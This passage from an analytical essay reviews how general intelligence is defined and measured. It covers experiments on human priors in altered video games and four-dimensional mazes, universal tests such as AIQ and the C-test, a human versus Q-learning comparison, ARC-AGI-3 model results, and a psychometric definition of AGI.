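This is the most sensible of the three positions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they can't quantify the range of environments. This doesn't matter when one system can learn everything another can and more, because it is then more general under any reasonable weighting of environments. When each can learn things the other can't, the ranking depends on the weighting, as it did for agents P and R.

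Goertzel and Monroe also treat generality as fuzzy. They note that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in 17, and that most of us are much better at seduction than at factoring large numbers. They explain this unevenness with what Goertzel calls the *mind-world correspondence principle*. Under this principle, a system with limited resources can be generally intelligent in a complex environment only if patterns in its own activity resemble patterns in that environment. For example, they think hierarchy is so prominent in the brain because our surroundings are full of hierarchies, in which small parts make up larger ones.

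If that is right, human intelligence is general, but less so in environments that differ more from our own. Researchers can test this, at least roughly, by putting people in altered environments.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues defend specialization. They point out that an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and that competition between firms also favours those that fit their market. They want AI researchers to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of generality. They define this as the ability to learn to outdo people at every human task and to learn useful tasks that people can't do, and they would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

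They favour building such systems with models that learn from unlabelled data and predict how the world will change, but the definition doesn't require any particular design or a single machine that does everything.

Their own definition has some trouble with each of the tests they apply to others: feasibility, consistency and assessability.

Learning tasks as they come up is more feasible than mastering them all in advance. Taken literally, though, the definition is still impossible to meet, because a careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can exceed perfect play. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. The definition also sets no limit on the time or data a system may use to learn a task, even though Goldfeder and colleagues reject Hassabis's claim about brains because it leaves out these limits.

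They avoid the contradiction they see in other definitions simply by not using the word "general". But they say human performance isn't the natural reference point for progress, and then require a system to outdo humans at every human task. "Useful" presumably also means useful to people. In terms of Goertzel's formula, their definition puts all the weight on things people do or want done, so it is a version of the human-benchmark reading with a higher pass mark and a somewhat longer list of tasks.

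Assessment is the hardest of the three. They criticize OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. We can measure how fast a system learns a single task, but a score for the whole system needs a set of tasks too, with a weight and a target level for each. Suppose one system reaches amateur strength at Go after 100 games and never improves further, while another takes 1,000 games to reach that level and becomes a champion after 10,000. The first adapts faster if the target is amateur strength, and the second does if the target is higher. Measuring hours or electricity instead of games could also change the ranking.

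Learning speed is still worth measuring, because a fixed list of skills can't show how a system would handle a task that isn't on it. But speed depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this and say that adaptable systems need strong assumptions about the world. This dependence also leaves open how much of people's own learning speed comes from knowing their surroundings.

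### A video game without the familiar clues

*Prior knowledge* is what an agent assumes about the world before it encounters a task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on it by changing a game so that this knowledge no longer helped.

Dubey and colleagues built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and then reach a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Dying sends the player back to the start. They then changed how the game looked while keeping the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody could play more than one. They told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them what the goal was.

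| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal, but climbing them takes alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (for example, ice creams for spikes and fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
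| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks cover the platforms and hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Knowing about keys and doors helped players. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key first, but with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. Players could still see that the blocks stood out from the background and go to investigate them. Hiding this clue with decoys slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. Very general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth exploring and that things that look alike behave alike, mattered more than specific facts about keys or spikes.

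Changes to the physics slowed players less. When Dubey and colleagues turned the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, players took about three minutes to finish.

Without any of the visual clues, people took 11 times as long as in the original game and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The time limit was 30 minutes, so the 20-minute average probably understates how much harder this version was.

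The altered games might simply have been harder to look at. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave several versions of a smaller game to a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference to the program. But it needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption about visual similarity built into its type of neural network.

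This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it. The program couldn't solve the full-sized game, and the averages include only runs in which it succeeded. Clashing textures might also make the screen hard for people to read without affecting a program.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with extra rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The universal-benchmark reading includes many environments where human assumptions would be wrong in this way, and a person could do worse than a very simple agent in those environments.

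### How much is left without them

These results largely support LeCun. The altered games had the same structure as the original, but people were much slower at them because the games no longer looked like anything they knew. Most computable environments would be far stranger than even the hardest version in the table, which still had gravity, a flat screen and a figure that moved when the player pressed an arrow key.

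But people without these clues still learned quickly by the standards of the time. In a simpler game that Dubey and colleagues used as a first example, 40 people needed about 3,000 actions to finish, and another 40 needed about 6,500 when the textures were changed. The learning program needed about 4 million in both cases. At the same pace, the 20 minutes people took to solve the larger game without visual clues is around 65,000 actions, less than 2 percent of what the program needed for the simpler game.

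The experiment can't explain this remaining advantage. Some of it must come from knowledge that the researchers didn't remove, including the expectation that games have goals and that moving up or to the right is usually progress. The rest may come from a better way of learning. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual clues, reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times, but they didn't report results from other players.

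People also learn much of this knowledge. Dubey and colleagues note that babies seem to have a basic idea of objects by two months, start grouping similar things at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. This order roughly matches how much each kind of knowledge matters in the game. An adult who plays a video game using a fact learned in infancy shows a kind of generality, because the knowledge carries over to a task that nobody had in mind when they learned it. A child who grew up in a very different world might have learned different things equally well, but no experiment on adults can show that.

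An AI system trained on human material can also come to rely on familiar appearances. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent that learns by replaying its past experiences, with a model trained on pictures and text choosing the most useful ones. In a test based on the 2018 experiment, the researchers altered only the pictures that this model saw, for example by showing it keys that looked like lava. The agent still saw the normal game, but it learned more slowly and succeeded less often. The same happened when abstract patterns replaced the objects.

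### Small changes to familiar games

People cope much better when a change leaves most of their knowledge intact. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, had about 130 people play Atari games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded the score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. In one altered game, the cars on a road had stopped moving, which made crossing trivial.

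People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in a game that added constantly chasing police cars, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the researchers had changed the maze. The AI agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of continuous play, but most did much worse on most of the altered versions. Even the most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Earlier work had found that agents playing *Pong* relied on the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was, so they failed when the opponent stopped moving.

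The comparison favours people. Blüml and colleagues chose changes that hurt most of the agents and that they expected people to handle well, and most of the changes made the games easier. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents had finished training. The agents used methods that are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about today's best AI systems. The results do show that people often learn what a game is about instead of memorizing what works, much as Beth learns the map. The new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze may be an exception. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players had learned safe paths that were useless in the new layout, though the players may also have been tired.

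### Learning a fourth dimension

Several researchers have tested people in four-dimensional spaces, though nobody has tested them in 17 dimensions. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews these experiments. They bear more directly on Goertzel and Monroe's remark than experiments with altered video games do, because the space itself is unfamiliar.

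In the earliest experiment, five adults practised at home for several weeks on a computer maze with four spatial dimensions. Colours from red to blue showed their position along the fourth dimension. At the end of each maze, they had to point back to the start. They improved quickly over about 20 attempts, levelled off, and improved again after about 160. They also did better than two simulated players that used only three-dimensional reasoning.

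The psychologist Ranxiao Wang objected that players could solve the maze without really grasping a fourth dimension. In Wang's own experiment, three adults watched four-dimensional objects rotate and estimated their *hypervolume*, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. Their estimates rose and fell with the true values, even without feedback. Another researcher then questioned whether this task requires picturing four dimensions either.

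The largest experiment had 12 participants, who spent up to three hours exploring a four-dimensional cube before trying to navigate around it. Eight reached at least 70 percent of the checkpoints, three did poorly and one dropped out.

Adults can therefore learn to do something useful in a kind of space that no human ancestor ever encountered, which fits Hassabis's view of the brain better than LeCun's. However, they may be using shortcuts. Ogmen and colleagues compare this possibility with experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice the wearers learned to act correctly and could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them.

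If intelligence is defined by performance, it matters how well someone does in a four-dimensional maze and how much practice they need, but not whether they really picture the space or work out the answer another way. The evidence on performance and practice is thin, because the groups were very small and mostly made up of college students. Ogmen and colleagues also suggest that people might be able to learn higher dimensions in early childhood and lose the ability later, in which case tests on adults would underestimate what a human brain can do.

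## Experiments that give people and machines the same universal test

Altered video games and four-dimensional mazes are still tasks that researchers chose. Measuring how people do under the universal-benchmark reading would require drawing tasks from the whole range of computable environments and giving the same ones to people and machines. Nobody can do this exactly, because no program can compute the Legg-Hutter score, but researchers have built several approximate tests, and people have taken two of them.

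### Sampling environments from random programs

Shane Legg and Joel Veness built the most direct approximation, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ), in 2011 and described it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It avoids the search for shortest programs by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get most of the weight even though every sampled program counts equally.

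The programs are written in an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape of numbers, raise or lower the number there, read input, write output and repeat instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces a random number, so environments could involve chance. In each round, the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward and an observation. For example, the program ",.." reads an action and writes it twice, once as the reward and once as the observation, so the agent earns most by always choosing the action with the highest number.

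The test works like this:

1. Generate a random program, and discard it if it has no instruction to read or none to write.
2. Let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds, such as 100,000. Discard the program if any round takes more than 1,000 steps of computation. (About 90 percent stay within the limit.)
3. Run it again with all the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages 0.
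4. Average the rewards, which range from −100 to +100, over all the programs.

Legg and Veness compared six agents and tested all but the slowest agent on 10,000 programs. One acted at random. Another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three used versions of *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation and adjusts it after every reward. The sixth, MC-AIXI, is an approximation of AIXI that can actually run. It learns a limited model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

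In tests of 100,000 rounds per program, the random agent scored 0, as intended. The other agents, from lowest to highest score, were Freq, the simplest Q-learner, a Q-learner that also credits earlier actions for a reward, one that sets its own learning rate, and MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter tests, every learner scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the others kept their order.

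The ranking also held up when Legg and Veness tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, longer observations, a higher limit on computation, and rewards that counted for less later on. However, these were all variations on one language, BF, and a language designed for the purpose can make almost any agent look good. Legg and Veness find some reassurance in BF being the first language they tried. That is reasonable, but they also tuned each learner to its best settings, and a sensible ranking of six fairly simple programs is weak evidence for a measure meant to cover every possible agent.

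They also describe how a more elaborate language could build in three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that challenges would come up about as often as they do in reality. This would move the test towards the human-benchmark reading without changing the procedure.

No people took the AIQ test, but Legg and Veness looked through some of its environments themselves. They found the ones from programs of fewer than 5 symbols dull, and many from programs of around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

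### The C-test

People had already taken an older test based on similar mathematics, the *C-test*, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Its questions look like the letter series in IQ tests, but a computer generates them and calculates their difficulty. Difficulty is the length of the shortest program that produces the series plus the logarithm of its running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this can be computed, but Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion others.

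Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give these examples:

- Difficulty 9: a, d, g, j, … (the answer is m)
- Difficulty 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (the answer is g)

The harder one alternates between a series running backwards from "a" and another that skips every second letter.

The test leaves out any series with two equally simple continuations. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is "c" if each letter appears once more than the one before, but "d" if every letter after the first appears twice. Excluding such series partly answers the complaint that the right answer to a series is only a matter of taste.

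People got fewer series right as the calculated difficulty rose, and their results correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. So a difficulty scale computed without any data on people predicts what people find hard.

The C-test also adds up results differently from the Legg-Hutter score, which gives most of its weight to simple environments. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) explains that the C-test groups questions by difficulty and gives each level the same weight, or gives harder levels more. Most examiners would prefer the C-test's approach, since few would give nearly all the marks to the easiest questions.

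But a good C-test result doesn't show that a machine is generally intelligent. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a relatively simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that this exposes a limit of the C-test too. The C-test's letter series also don't test exploration, because the test-taker can't try something and see what happens.

### A test that adapts to whoever takes it

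In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the *anytime test*, which puts the test-taker in interactive environments. They thought sampling environments by their Legg-Hutter weights would work badly. They estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95 percent of the weight, so the same trivial ones would keep coming up. In many others, nothing the agent did would affect its reward. They therefore admit only environments in which the agent's choices can always still affect its reward and an agent acting at random averages a reward of 0.

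An examiner also doesn't know in advance whether the test-taker is brilliant or dull, or whether it acts in microseconds or minutes. The test handles this as follows:

1. Start with an environment of the lowest complexity and allow one microsecond.
2. Record the average reward, which is between −1 and 1.
3. Raise the complexity if the reward was positive and lower it if it was negative, in proportion to the reward. At complexity 4, an average reward of 0.5 leads to complexity 5.
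4. Allow half as much time again, and pick an environment that the agent hasn't seen.
5. Stop whenever convenient, and report the average reward over all the environments so far.

The time allowed for each environment starts at a microsecond, which is too short for a person to do anything. After 34 environments it reaches about one second, and the whole test has taken only about two seconds. After another 12 it reaches about two minutes. The link between rewards and complexity also discourages cheating, because an agent could return to easy environments only by doing badly enough to lower its own score.

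The final average seems to be the weakest part. It gives rewards in hard and easy environments the same weight, even though a strong agent reaches the hard ones sooner and spends more of the test on them.

### Twenty people and a Q-learner

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a Q-learning program a simplified version of this test. The simplified version used a narrow set of environments and didn't adapt to the test-taker.

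Each exercise took place on a small set of cells, with actions that led from one cell to another. Two characters called Good and Evil moved in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see all the cells and both characters but had to work out which character was Good, and then how to follow it and avoid Evil.

The 20 participants were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each did seven exercises, with three cells in the smallest and nine in the largest. The exercises allowed between 20 and 80 moves each, 350 in total, which the experimenters expected to take about 20 minutes. The program then did the same 20 sets of exercises. On the screen, cells were coloured squares and the characters were neutral symbols. The experimenters avoided symbols like a skull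 and crossbones for Evil, because they would have given people a hint.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (a random player gets 0) | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The program did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.506). If people and the program were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. With only 20 participants, the experiment can't show that they were equally good. The published figures imply a 95 percent range for the difference, from people leading by about 0.05 to the program leading by about 0.09. A large human advantage on these exercises is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

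The number of cells made no significant difference either. But both people and the program earned less when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured this complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink the patterns.

The researchers helped the program by choosing its two main settings from 400 combinations, testing each in 1,000 random environments for 10,000 moves per environment, or 4 billion moves in all. People had the advantage of being able to carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next, while the program started each one afresh.

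### Is the measure wrong, or the sample?

The researchers had expected people to score higher. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis from the same project, checked whether differences in scores matched the real differences one would expect between the systems, and found that they didn't. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the tests probably weren't general enough.

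Most people would share that judgement, but it assumes the human-benchmark reading. A universal test was meant to avoid deciding beforehand who should score well. LeCun, who thinks human intelligence is specialized, could accept the tie as a valid result, because he would not expect people to excel in environments unlike their own. Someone who thinks any good measure must rank people far above a table of numbers could treat the tie as evidence against the universal measure.

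Neither conclusion is reliable, because the exercises covered very little of the universal range. They had at most nine cells, and Good and Evil never reacted to the player's actions. Legg and Veness object that the exercises are far from the measure they were meant to approximate. They suspect that people failed to win because the exercises consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

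Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also blame the environments, but they think a more faithful sample would have much the same problem. In their view, weighting by simplicity favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in highly complex environments. They would give more weight to environments where knowledge builds up over time and where others respond to what the agent does.

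Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give an example of a complex environment that would seem simple to almost everyone. A player has two possible actions at each step. One particular sequence of moves leads to something intricate, and every other sequence leads to something trivial. The environment's complexity is high, but if the sequence is ten moves long, a player choosing at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the intricate part.

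In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo proposes measuring difficulty by the complexity of the simplest strategy that does well, instead of the complexity of the environment. An environment might take thousands of lines of code to describe and still reward anyone who always presses the left button, so it would count as easy. This measure seems an improvement, and it keeps the test independent of human tasks, although someone must still choose how much weight to give each level of difficulty.

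Another possible reason people did no better than the program is that the test's neutral symbols kept them from using knowledge they normally rely on. People also struggled in Dubey and colleagues' video game once its objects no longer looked familiar. The neutral symbols didn't put the program at a disadvantage, because it had no knowledge of what a picture such as a skull means. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't test a version with familiar pictures, so their results can't show how much this mattered. If people did much better when Good was shown as a shopkeeper handing out samples and Evil as a pickpocket, missing knowledge would be a large part of the explanation.

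Longer exercises might not have helped people either. The researchers note that Q-learning needs many moves to reach its best performance, so longer exercises could have favoured the program. Participants also found some of the most complex patterns very difficult.

The limited sample is the best-supported explanation, because the researchers and their critics agree that the environments were too simple. The experiment does show that in 2011 an ordinary learning program could keep up with university staff on tasks that neither had seen before.

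### Language models

Very little work of this kind exists for language models. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) is typical. It cites Legg and Hutter's definition, then measures intelligence as the average score on ordinary benchmarks, whose tasks people chose. Most tests that do use complexity involve sequences. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), for instance, has models write the shortest program they can that reproduces a given sequence.

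*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tested specialized forecasting models and chatbots. The forecasting models had to predict the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones, so guessing would be right half the time. On sequences with a hidden rule, the best model was right 70 percent of the time and two others barely 50 percent. When chatbots had to find a formula or program behind longer sequences of numbers, they more often just repeated the sequence as it became more complex. The chatbots included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers didn't give people the same tasks, and write that they wouldn't necessarily expect people to do well.

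Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper updates the C-test for more recent models. It replaces the tiny programming language with a small language model, Qwen3-14B, and the programs with hints in plain English. One series begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F. These are the first letters of the symbols for the chemical elements, and the hint "chemical elements" might be enough for the small model to continue the series. A series is difficult if even the best hint is long or unlikely, or if the small model has to reason for a long time to use it.

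The pipeline generated 151 series, of which 51 passed every check. Twelve models then had to give the next five terms of each, all correctly. Success fell as difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped below a two-thirds success rate at about 129 bits of difficulty and below one third at about 190. The hardest series was at 380 bits. The small model can help set questions that much stronger models fail, because it only has to check an answer the test-maker already knows.

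This version of the C-test falls between the two readings. Its mathematics comes from the universal side, but "simple" now means easy to describe to a system that has absorbed human culture. The chemical series would have looked almost random in the original test's language. The results are therefore more relevant to human life, but less relevant to how models do across all computable environments. The model ranking is also similar to one based on ordinary benchmarks (a correlation of 0.76 across the ten models in both). Hernández-Orallo didn't give this version to people, so the results don't compare them with the models.

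Interactive tasks are a possible next step for his test. No published study seems to have given a language model the AIQ, the anytime test or the exercises with Good and Evil. The AIQ would be expensive because running 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each requires a billion decisions. The seven exercises that people did in 2011 would require only 350 decisions.

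## Tests that take human performance as the standard

Existing universal tests sample only a small part of the computable environments. Most people who want to measure progress towards AGI instead choose tasks that humans can do, then compare a machine's results with human results. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar video games, measures how efficiently a system learns something new. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues takes ten mental abilities of an educated adult and measures how much of each a system has.

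### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC-AGI-3 is based on the ideas of the AI researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can write the solution into a program, as with chess, or train a system on so much data that nearly every situation resembles one it has already seen. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

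Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it starts with and what it experiences. In his formula, each task contributes roughly this amount:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

- *Value* is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- *Skill* is the level of performance that the system reaches.
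- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of a good solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. It is close to 0 if the test merely repeats the practice.
- *Priors* are the share of a good solution that the system's starting state already contains.
- *Experience* is the new and relevant information that the system receives during practice, measured against the same solution.

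Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, averaged over all the tasks in a chosen scope. The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed in general, so nobody can calculate the result exactly.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4, and value and skill both count as 1. The first starts with 0.2 of the solution and needs practice worth 0.3, so it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. The second starts with 0.5 of the solution and needs practice worth 0.5, so it scores 0.4/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, even though both perform equally well. A program that starts with the whole solution scores 0, because it has nothing left to work out.

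Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable, because a doctor who recognizes a rare disease may be drawing on thirty years of practice, and the formula lowers the doctor's score for all of that practice.

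### Why Chollet ties the scope to people

The value term in Chollet's formula works much like Goertzel's weights. Someone could assign value to every computable task, so the formula fits either definition of general intelligence. Chollet assigns value only to tasks within human experience and explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents.

Part of Chollet's argument is that human intelligence is specialized, which LeCun also believes. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of athletic tests would probably reveal a general factor like Spearman's g. But nobody would conclude that a fit person can handle any physical environment, including the surface of Venus. Chollet thinks the mind, similarly, can handle far more tasks than evolution prepared it for, including algebra and playing the piano, but only a small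 fraction of all conceivable tasks.

In one of Chollet's examples, people have to find a route through every point on a map. If there aren't too many points, they quickly find a route close to the shortest possible. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule based on always picking the farthest point. Chollet also says that people are effectively unable to handle four dimensions, but this overstates the limitation, since some adults have learned to find their way around four-dimensional mazes.

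Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, and psychologists check the tests against things people value, such as success at school. Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence needs a defined scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can currently assess meaningfully. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

The practical point is persuasive, especially since researchers had trouble interpreting the tie between people and a simple learning program. But "necessary" is too strong. The AIQ test ranks programs without referring to people, though the ranking depends on the choice of programming language. Chollet also allows that future systems could have a broader scope than people, and says they would then be more intelligent than us. Measuring how much broader would require a scale that extends beyond human tasks.

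### Games without instructions

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced the first in a series of tests now run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), consists of 135 short games.

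Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and AI models are told only that they are playing a game and should try to win. The player has to experiment, work out how things behave, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

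The designers relied only on what developmental psychologists call *core knowledge*, the assumptions people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and collide, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside. The games contain no letters, numbers, keys or flowers, and green doesn't mean "go". This removes some of the clues that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' video game. Although unfamiliar, the games still suit a human mind because they keep the assumption that distinct objects exist and are worth exploring, which Dubey and colleagues found to matter more.

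An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level. The foundation divides a human baseline by the system's count and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

To set the baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The foundation paid them between $115 and $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Each person could attempt a game only once, and staff prompted them to finish up after 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the final set only if at least two of them completed every level.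 The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in another.

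In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model loses its private reasoning after each request, so it has to write notes on anything it will need later. The other setup keeps this reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI had pushed for the switch to this setup over the summer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

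Astra's scores also varied with the amount of reasoning that the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort makes a large difference in the standard setup and almost none when Astra keeps its reasoning. This suggests that Astra mostly had trouble keeping track of what it had worked out, and much less trouble with the games themselves. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage in the standard setup, which also has the advantage of treating every company's models alike. But for a comparison with people, it seems fairer to let the model keep its reasoning, since the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

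In that setup, at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. Systems that must run offline are much further behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an entry in the official competition, which bars network access and allows nine hours of computing. The entry scored 16.53 on the hidden games.

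Astra's result doesn't settle how intelligent it is by Chollet's formula. Counting actions is a good way to measure experience within a game, but it ignores priors. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of data before it saw the first grid, and the score doesn't show how much this helped. In 2019, Chollet wrote that researchers shouldn't use this kind of test to compare people with systems that have more built-in knowledge than people are born with. (The human players also had decades of experience behind them, so the comparison isn't clean on their side either.)

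Training can affect the results. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colour for each number, although the testers hadn't mentioned the colours or the name of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Astra is therefore unlikely to have achieved its score by memorizing solutions, but practice on similar games could still have helped.

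Cost doesn't count toward the score either. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. People cost about $13 per attempted game, plus bonuses. Astra therefore needed fewer actions than people but cost far more per game.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* tests both what a system can already do and how it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this definition precise, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

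One standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and based their ten on the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
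|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning are the sum of five scores. It got full marks for deduction (2 points), working out what other people believe (2) and planning (1), and 2 of the 4 points for finding the rule behind a pattern. It got nothing for adaptation, worth 1 point, in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback on each attempt.

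GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories is the most striking result. One sample question asks for the name of a person the test-taker met yesterday, and another asks for the ending of a story from the day before. Although GPT-5 could discuss almost any published novel, it couldn't reliably learn something one day and use it the next.

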